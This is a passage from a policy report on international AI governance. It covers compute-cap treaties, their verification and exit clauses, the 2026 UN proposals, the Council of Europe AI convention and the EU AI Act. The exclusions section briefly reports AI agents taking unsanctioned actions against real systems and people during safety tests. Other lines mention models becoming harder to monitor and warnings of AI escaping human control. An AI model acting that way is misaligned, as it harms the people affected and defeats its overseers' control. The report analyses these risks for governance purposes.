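- Accredited private firms could check whether the developer protects the model from theft.
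- Such firms could also assess how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused.

To find developers who avoid the audits, states would track chip sales and shipments and look for undeclared data centres. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers use. Inspectors would visit sites routinely and when another state suspected a violation. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out these visits, because states would trust it more than they trust one another.

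The proposal is much less developed on what happens when a state breaks the rules. Each government is ultimately responsible for enforcement on its own territory, and the proposal sets no sanctions for a government that refuses to order a pause. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers a partial remedy by allowing the other parties to suspend or end the treaty after a serious breach, if they all agree. But that would free them to race as well, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

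The proposal has no withdrawal clause either. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty without one generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The United States would then have to trust a Chinese institute's assessment of a Chinese model, and China would have to trust American assessments of American models.

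#### Caps on computing power

Other authors would forbid training above a set amount of compute, regardless of audit results. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a UN "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" in 2023. It would set up an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research, and its parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation has a cap in two stages, with a joint laboratory in between.

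Robert Trager and colleagues would instead require a licence above a threshold, and the campaign group PauseAI would make further development depend on test results. The proposed thresholds, which Scholefield and colleagues collect, differ enormously.

| Proposal or law | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Nobody may train the model |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory may train it; above 2.5 × 10²⁵, nobody may |
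| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | The developer needs a licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | The developer must pass evaluations |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The provider has extra duties |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the government |

Miotti and Wasil's cap is one ten-thousandth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. The treaty drafters chose lower numbers than the legislators to leave a margin of safety, but a cap this low would also forbid a lot more ordinary work.

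Finke finds two approaches to breaches in the literature on AI agreements. Under the usual approach in international law, the other parties impose sanctions or take the matter to the Security Council. Under the technical approach, the parties would jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop the machines by withholding its key. That would make the penalty immediate, but it requires infrastructure that does not yet exist, and a military power would have to let a rival switch off its data centres.

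Some of these authors also describe how a cap could end. Aaron Scher and colleagues, whose 2025 proposal Finke uses as a model, would lift theirs after experts reached a consensus that methods for controlling superhuman AI work. They would also require strong controls on the technology's misuse and spread, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring.

#### Finke's five-year limit

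Finke concentrates on the end of the agreement, which earlier proposals had treated only briefly. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement limiting compute, and that some less capable states have not. A new organisation would spend the first five years working out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the limit. Those conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.

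If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing for a burst of development.

Finke considers several other tests for raising the limit, including a period without AI incidents. Such a record would be weak evidence that stronger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. A council of experts voting on the limit might judge the danger better, but governments could resent giving it the decision. Finke would have the organisation propose conditions and the parties accept or reject them.

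A single party could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if "extraordinary events" justified it. Many arms-control treaties have a similar clause. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons requires six months' notice, and the Biological Weapons Convention requires three. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. A state outside the agreement that acquired enough chips to train a model at the limit would still need a data centre, so the members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

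The exit clause makes the treaty easier to sign but weakens it. A government that wanted to leave for commercial reasons could describe a competitor's progress as an extraordinary event, and no court would decide whether it was one. Parties to earlier treaties have disagreed about such withdrawals. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

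### Ageing thresholds and unproven verification

A compute threshold becomes less restrictive as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given model every year. After five years, the length of the treaty's first term in Finke's proposal, developers would need only a thirty-second as much. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began, which is above the EU's current threshold. Finke accepts this and describes the limit as a way to slow development, not to stop it.

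Regular revision of the compute threshold would help. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, recommend it as often as every couple of months. Ordinary treaty amendments could not keep up. Scholefield and colleagues solve this problem by letting the safety institutes change the threshold, but a government would then have to sign without knowing what its developers would be allowed to do in three years. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the compute used for initial training, or also the compute used to improve a model afterwards and to run it.

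Tests of the models themselves are no more settled. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and no tester can foresee every dangerous ability. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help anyone build a weapon, but a good score does not prove that it can. An institute that ordered a pause on such evidence would face a strong challenge from the developer. The problem may be getting worse. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

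The outlook for monitoring hardware is better, though still mixed. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs records and financial intelligence the most feasible methods, followed by satellite remote sensing, inspections and, last, devices built into the chips. These devices could reveal where a chip is or whether it is linked to thousands of others, but they need more research, and owners might have to modify or replace their existing chips.

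These methods suit a treaty that limits very large data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. They are much less suited to a very low threshold, such as 10²¹ FLOP, because inspectors would have to watch far smaller facilities, of which there are many more. Critics are right that nobody has shown that an AI treaty could be verified as a whole, but their objection is weaker against a high threshold.

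### Depth and participation

The more a treaty requires, the fewer states tend to join it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the standard account of this problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They call an agreement deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. States often comply with shallow agreements because these require little more than they were already doing, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaty was undemanding.

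Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement, because a state gains more by breaking them. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 1 was just enough to cancel the gain from racing. That would be more than enough to enforce a duty to report accidents, which is a small burden on a government, but not a halt to all frontier training if cheating were worth 5. Negotiators can strengthen the penalty, which will keep some states from joining, or weaken the duty until the penalty is sufficient.

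Andrew Guzman explains in *The Design of International Agreements* (2005) why states so often choose weaker commitments. States can make a commitment more credible by putting it in a treaty, providing for monitoring, and accepting a compulsory procedure for settling disputes. Each of these increases what a state loses by violating the commitment, which makes a violation less likely. But each also increases the parties' combined loss when a violation does happen, so governments may prefer terms that are easier to break. Guzman and Meyer later applied the same reasoning to soft law.

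Treaty designers have tried to make demanding terms more attractive to states. Trager and colleagues suggest an international organisation that would certify states that enforce common standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest, which would make staying out expensive. Other proposals offer members a share in the benefits of AI or access to a joint laboratory. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend a framework convention, which starts with general duties and adds specific ones in later protocols. At the start, they would list the protocols and set dates for negotiating them, so that the parties could not stop at the general duties.

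#### A treaty without the United States or China

Scholefield and colleagues say that a treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States joined a treaty that froze its progress and China stayed outside, China would catch up in about seven months, long before a five-year term ended. An American government would be unlikely to accept those terms, and if it did, it would probably soon withdraw under the exit clause.

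If China joined without the United States, the leading developers would remain outside the limits. If both stayed out, the treaty would mostly restrict companies that are not at the frontier. The members would still have some influence through trade. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines. Members could also refuse to buy models from developers that did not meet their standards.

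Such a boycott would hurt the members themselves. According to Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies can either adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, or limit their use and risk falling behind. The Uppsala memo recommends that these countries pool their computing power, energy, data and talent to build competitive frontier models. That would reduce their dependence and give them more weight in negotiations, but also add another competitor to the race.

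A smaller treaty could still be a useful first step. In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used a mathematical model to show that a group that begins with its most willing members and gradually admits others can reach deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the start. European states and Canada could agree on audits and inspections among themselves and show that they work. But under this strategy, the two states whose conduct matters most for AI would join last, perhaps only after the most dangerous models already existed.

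The alternative is a treaty that includes both powers but requires little of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means, so a ban on states doing so with AI would add little to their duties. Also requiring states to test AI models for the ability to help develop these weapons would achieve more, but it would be harder to agree on.

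### What governments and companies asked for in 2026

According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022. Most of the proposals made that autumn were requests to start negotiating, and they called for quite different agreements.

#### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

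Norway and Finland launched a joint call on 21 September. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders or foreign ministers from these 20 countries had signed it at its launch:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
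- **Africa, North America and Oceania:** Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa

Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an announcement in Finnish, counts 22 leaders because it includes von der Leyen and two signatories from Finland. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the next day, gave the number of countries as 21. Others could still endorse the text. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

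The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They ask governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

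The Call is not binding. It describes testing as mandatory but places the requirement in the companies' own protocols, and it proposes only that states explore creating an institution. A treaty that created one and gave it powers of inspection would bind the states that joined.

#### The Security Council meeting

France convened the Security Council on 23 September for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. The French foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global system of AI governance.

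Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for frontier AI to be licensed. OpenAI head Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning others about new threats. Amodei proposed narrow agreements, as well as evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models.

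Licensing would demand the most from developers, since a regulator could refuse permission. Altman's standards and channels could work without a treaty, like the incident channel that the United States and China announced that month. The meeting was a briefing, so these proposals remained requests. The Security Council can make binding decisions, which all UN members agree to carry out under Article 25 of the UN Charter. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, and the American and Russian speakers both opposed international control.

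#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Zeff and colleagues report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a new international body for "technology stability", which would help decide the standards and limits that apply to AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board has considerable influence on banking rules, but its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. An AI board on the same model would issue recommendations, and governments would decide whether to turn them into law.

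In November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to support the board. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also asked the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. A board without legal powers would need such independent evidence for its constraints to have any effect.

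#### Red lines and the EU's global pact

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign supported by scientists, economists, former diplomats and others, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding international limits that no AI developer may cross. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reports that the campaign wants clear prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee the agreement. The article also points out that the campaign leaves governments to settle the details, which is the difficult part. No such binding agreement existed in early December 2026.

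The EU renewed its own efforts in November. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in the midterm elections, a win partly due to voters' worries about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on worldwide rules, but expected the talks to be slow. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

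The EU has not settled whether the pact would be a treaty. A deal in the G7 or the G20 would probably be another political statement. US agreement to a treaty would also be harder to get than the election result might suggest. The US president negotiates treaties and can ratify them only after two-thirds of the senators voting approve. A friendlier Congress can pass laws on AI or press the White House to negotiate, but it cannot commit the country to a treaty that the president refuses to sign.

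## What the Council of Europe convention on AI requires

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed it that day. It is the only treaty that deals specifically with AI, so it is the best available evidence of what governments will accept in a legally binding text.

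### What a party has to do

The convention aims to make AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 1). It covers AI systems from design to retirement wherever they could interfere with any of these. Parties undertake to apply their existing human rights duties to AI. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

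Most articles require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has, such as a data protection act or a ban on discrimination. The drafters also accept administrative guidance and other non-binding measures. A country with strong human rights laws could therefore join without passing new ones.

The convention's principles are in Articles 7 to 13.

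| Article | Subject | What each party has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and autonomy | Have measures to respect them |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements, including on identifying AI-generated content |
| 9 | Accountability | Ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| 10 | Equality | Have measures against discrimination and to overcome inequalities |
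| 11 | Privacy | Ensure protection of privacy and personal data |
| 12 | Reliability | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability and trust |
| 13 | Safe innovation | Enable supervised test environments, "as appropriate" |

The last two principles are the weakest. Article 12 does not specify how reliable a system has to be, and Article 13 only calls upon parties to act.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who loses a benefit. Under Article 14, the state must ensure that the system and its use are documented, that the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that an authority will hear a complaint. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, and the drafters give human review as an example. These duties apply only to systems that could "significantly" affect human rights, and each party decides which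 systems qualify.

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and likely the harm is and continue throughout a system's life. They include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. A party must also consider whether any use of AI calls for a moratorium or a ban, but it does not have to impose one.

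Once the convention is in force, the parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. The conference can propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations do not bind the parties, though the drafters expect governments to consider them in good faith. Each party must also have an independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. That body can be part of a government agency that supervises AI.

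### The rule on private companies

Article 3 treats the public and private sectors differently. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs the welfare office's software. For all other private activity, it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and Ukraine differed on this choice. Each party must declare its choice and can change its declaration at any time.

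A party that chooses "other appropriate measures" still has a legal duty to deal with the risks that companies create, so critics who describe this as an opt-in go slightly too far. In GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first "binding" treaty on AI*, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that the opt-in makes the treaty not especially binding. Still, very little may satisfy the duty, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report accepts voluntary measures. A government could point to a pledge by its AI companies. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to tell apart, since the duty does not necessarily require new legislation.

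Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had declared their choice by October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can wait until they ratify.

#### How negotiators reached the compromise

The first draft was much stricter. Stoyanova compared the versions published during the talks and found that the one from June 2022 covered public and private actors alike. It gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. It also set out levels of risk and provided for bans on systems with unacceptable risks. The drafters had removed the risk levels by early 2023, and in July 2023 they removed the direct coverage of companies and most of the specific rights.

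The US government wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews to explain why. The Biden administration hoped that democracies would agree on how governments should use AI, partly because of the rivalry with China. But Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and the American negotiators did not want to act before it did. Industry groups also urged the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, to oppose binding duties for companies because they feared surrendering regulatory authority to an unelected European body, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*.

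The talks stalled in January 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. They wanted it to cover companies only where a government opted in, while the EU wanted companies covered unless a government opted out. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but they had leverage. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* points out that the treaty would have had less power and reach without their signatures.

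The final text gives every party a duty but lets each party choose how to meet it. The EU could accept this compromise because its AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. According to Hoxtell, the European Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, also cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text.

Outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of the wording came from the United States. The Council of Europe keeps states' negotiating positions confidential, as it usually does for its treaties, which Stoyanova warns makes any one state's influence hard to document. Civil society groups could not watch the drafting either. Bertuzzi's *Europe's Push to Regulate AI Accelerates* reports that the United States had asked for governments to draft the text in private. Still, press reports and Hoxtell's interviews give the same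 account of what the United States wanted, and the final text is much closer to it than the 2022 draft was.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the convention but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned before the last round of talks that leaving companies out would be "a blank check for Big Tech".

### Exclusions and enforcement

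A party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It does cover AI used in ordinary police work, and it covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security or defence. No international body can check a government's claim that a system serves national security.

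The exclusion for research matters more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to the research and development of systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Yet models can do harm at this stage. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. A government could reasonably decide that the convention covers tests like these, but the text does not settle the question.

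If parties disagree about what the convention requires, Article 29 directs them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. The convention creates no court and provides for no fines against states or companies. A party can leave for any reason with three months' notice. The only reservation allowed is for federal states, which can limit their obligations to fit the division of power between central and regional government. The United States could use it for matters that its constitution leaves to the individual states.

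People in Europe have an indirect route to a court. Someone who believes a government's use of AI has violated their rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights can apply to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. Stoyanova notes that this court regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that convention, so the AI convention's principles could influence its judgments. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan.

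### Signatures and ratifications

On the day the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's secretary general hoped for quick ratifications, Eunews reported. The EU ratified it 20 months later and was still the only signatory to have done so in October 2026. Some websites wrongly say the convention entered into force in November 2025; *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) notes that no signatory had ratified it by March 2026. Albania became the 21st and latest signatory on 15 June.

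The signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe members and five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name. Unless one does, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members will have to come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, or very small states such as Andorra and San Marino.

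If the four missing ratifications all arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports would be due by spring 2029.

### The study of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues asked what rules countries without a frontier developer have made for general-purpose AI. They chose 20 jurisdictions that have influence through their markets, regulation or regional role, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya.

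Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They kept 101 texts that either defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or addressed risks specific to it. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

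The Council of Europe convention did not qualify for inclusion in the study by Schwab and colleagues. It defines AI systems in general terms, and its article on risk management does not distinguish general-purpose models. It also does not mention loss of control or help with building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, either of which would have qualified it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that had negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty directed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

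This conclusion comes from reading the convention's text, not from measuring whether governments behaved differently after signing. The convention could not have imposed its main duties before entering into force. Once it is in force, a party will have to address the risks of a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, as with any other AI system within the convention's scope. But the party will have no specific duty to make the developer test the underlying model for dangerous capabilities, a requirement that supporters of a frontier AI treaty want.

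National laws mostly leave the same gap. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide laws in force that required AI providers to assess systemic risks.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU leads partly because they based some of their categories on the AI Act. They also chose the jurisdictions for variety, so the percentages may not hold for other countries.

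### The case for a framework convention

Defenders of the convention see it as a foundation for more specific rules. According to Stoyanova, the committee that did the preparatory work in 2020 gave three reasons for considering a framework: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join a general text, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so a protocol on frontier models could add the tests and thresholds that the convention lacks, much as the Montreal Protocol added exact rules to the ozone convention. If a government does not apply the principles to companies, the drafters expect its approach to develop as its own regulation evolves.

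General wording can also close loopholes. Stoyanova gives the example of an AI system that helps officials examine asylum claims. Under the AI Act, such a system can fall outside the "high-risk" category and its strict rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The convention has no such category, so its general obligations apply either way.

The convention does not require the parties to negotiate a protocol, and it sets no date for starting negotiations. Its amendment procedure is mainly for small changes, and every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. The convention could therefore remain as general as it is now if governments lose interest.

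The convention's other attraction is that states outside Europe can join. Eleven took part in the negotiations, and five of them have signed. The Lowy Institute's *First step long road global AI regulation* calls the convention one of the first formal agreements between the United States and the EU on regulating AI, but concedes that there is no proper enforcement regime. Hoxtell, too, expects the compromises to weaken the convention's effect, but thinks they made it easier for other countries to join and to adapt to new technology.

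A non-European state that took no part in negotiating the convention can join only after it enters into force, by invitation, and with the consent of every party. The Lowy Institute's description of the convention as open to all countries is therefore only partly true. China did not take part in the negotiations, and neither did any country in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. None of these countries can become a party until at least four more signatories ratify.

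## The case for binding regional law: the EU AI Act

The EU needed no foreign government's consent to regulate foreign AI developers, and supporters of regional law see this as its main advantage over a treaty. The AI Act sets the terms on which companies may sell AI in Europe, as EU law already does for cars and medicines. A developer that dislikes the terms has to weigh the burden of meeting them against the sales it would lose in a market of about 450 million people.

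Supporters also point out that the EU already has regulators, courts and procedures for collecting fines, which treaty drafters would have to create. American, Chinese and European developers all face the same duties in Europe, so none can undercut the others there by skipping safety tests. They still compete elsewhere, so the Act removes only part of the incentive to race.

Regional law is faster than a treaty but still takes years. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked. They adopted the Act in June 2024, and the Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

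### The Brussels effect

If the Act changed developers' conduct only in Europe, it would do little about risks that cross borders. Supporters expect wider results because of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2012 term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one product is simpler to make than two, or other governments may copy the rules. The EU's 2016 data protection regulation had both results. Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide, and many countries passed similar laws.

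Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The market must be so large that companies cannot afford to leave it. The regulator needs the expertise and the political will to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a product that meets them is also legal in other countries. Companies must be unable to avoid the rules by moving, so the effect is stronger for consumer goods than for finance, because a bank can shift its funds abroad while European consumers stay in Europe. Finally, a single worldwide version of a product must be cheaper than several regional ones.

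Apple's experience shows how much the last condition matters. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on the iPhones it sells everywhere. When another EU law forced it to accept rival app stores, it at first allowed them only in the EU. Making a second version of the phone's hardware costs much more than changing a software setting based on the customer's country.

A frontier model takes so much money and computing power to train that developers do not train a separate one for Europe. If a developer tests that model for dangerous capabilities or protects it from theft to satisfy the EU, customers everywhere benefit. Labels, content filters, product features and release dates, however, are easy to vary by country. The Act's duties on the most capable models should therefore spread further than its rules on what a chatbot tells its users. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus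 Anderljung, who studied the draft Act in 2022, also expected a Brussels effect for only some of its rules.

The conditions about the regulator are less certain to hold. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, which makes strict enforcement more expensive for the EU. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that other governments have also been slow to copy the rules on frontier models.

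### Banned practices, high-risk systems and transparency

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. Most AI systems, including spam filters, are at the lowest level, which carries no new duties.

The Act's top risk tier bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

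High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in power grids or surgical robots. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before selling it. Most of these requirements do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

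The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with AI, and people who publish deepfakes must label them. AI-generated content must carry markings that software can detect. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on these markings by the start of August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That code is separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

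Fines are highest for banned practices, at up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limit is 15 million euros or 3%.

### The duties on general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no single use, so legislators wrote separate rules for the companies that provide them. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer trained it with more than 10²³ FLOP.

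Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how their models work and give the companies that build products on them the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the content used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, so that regulators have someone to contact.

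#### Deciding which models pose systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers can estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds it.

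A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is comparably capable or influential. The criteria include test results, the number of users, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model.

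These rules deal with some of the problems of a fixed compute limit. The duties can still apply to an efficient new model that needed less computing power, provided the Commission notices it. The Commission can also change the threshold without reopening the whole law, by using a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission says the threshold is currently under review.

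#### The four additional duties

Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four more duties:

1. **Evaluate the model.** The provider must use up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
2. **Assess and reduce systemic risks.** This covers risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. The Commission's examples include cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
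3. **Report serious incidents.** The provider must track them and inform the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
4. **Protect the model.** Its cybersecurity has to be adequate, and so does the physical security of the machines that hold it.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025).

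Article 55 is binding but rather imprecise. It does not specify which tests a developer has to run, how long a delay is "undue", or how much remaining risk is too much. A court could eventually answer these questions. For now, most developers use the Code of Practice.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Companies that sign and follow it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Those that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

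The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. A longer chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter write a framework that explains how they identify risks, which levels of risk they accept and what they will do if a model exceeds them. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, and in most cases they must let independent experts evaluate the model.

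The Code is also much more exact than the Act about reporting incidents. Signatories have two days to send a first report if a model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to someone's health.

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, shows how the main developers divided.

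| Chapters signed | Companies |
|---|---|
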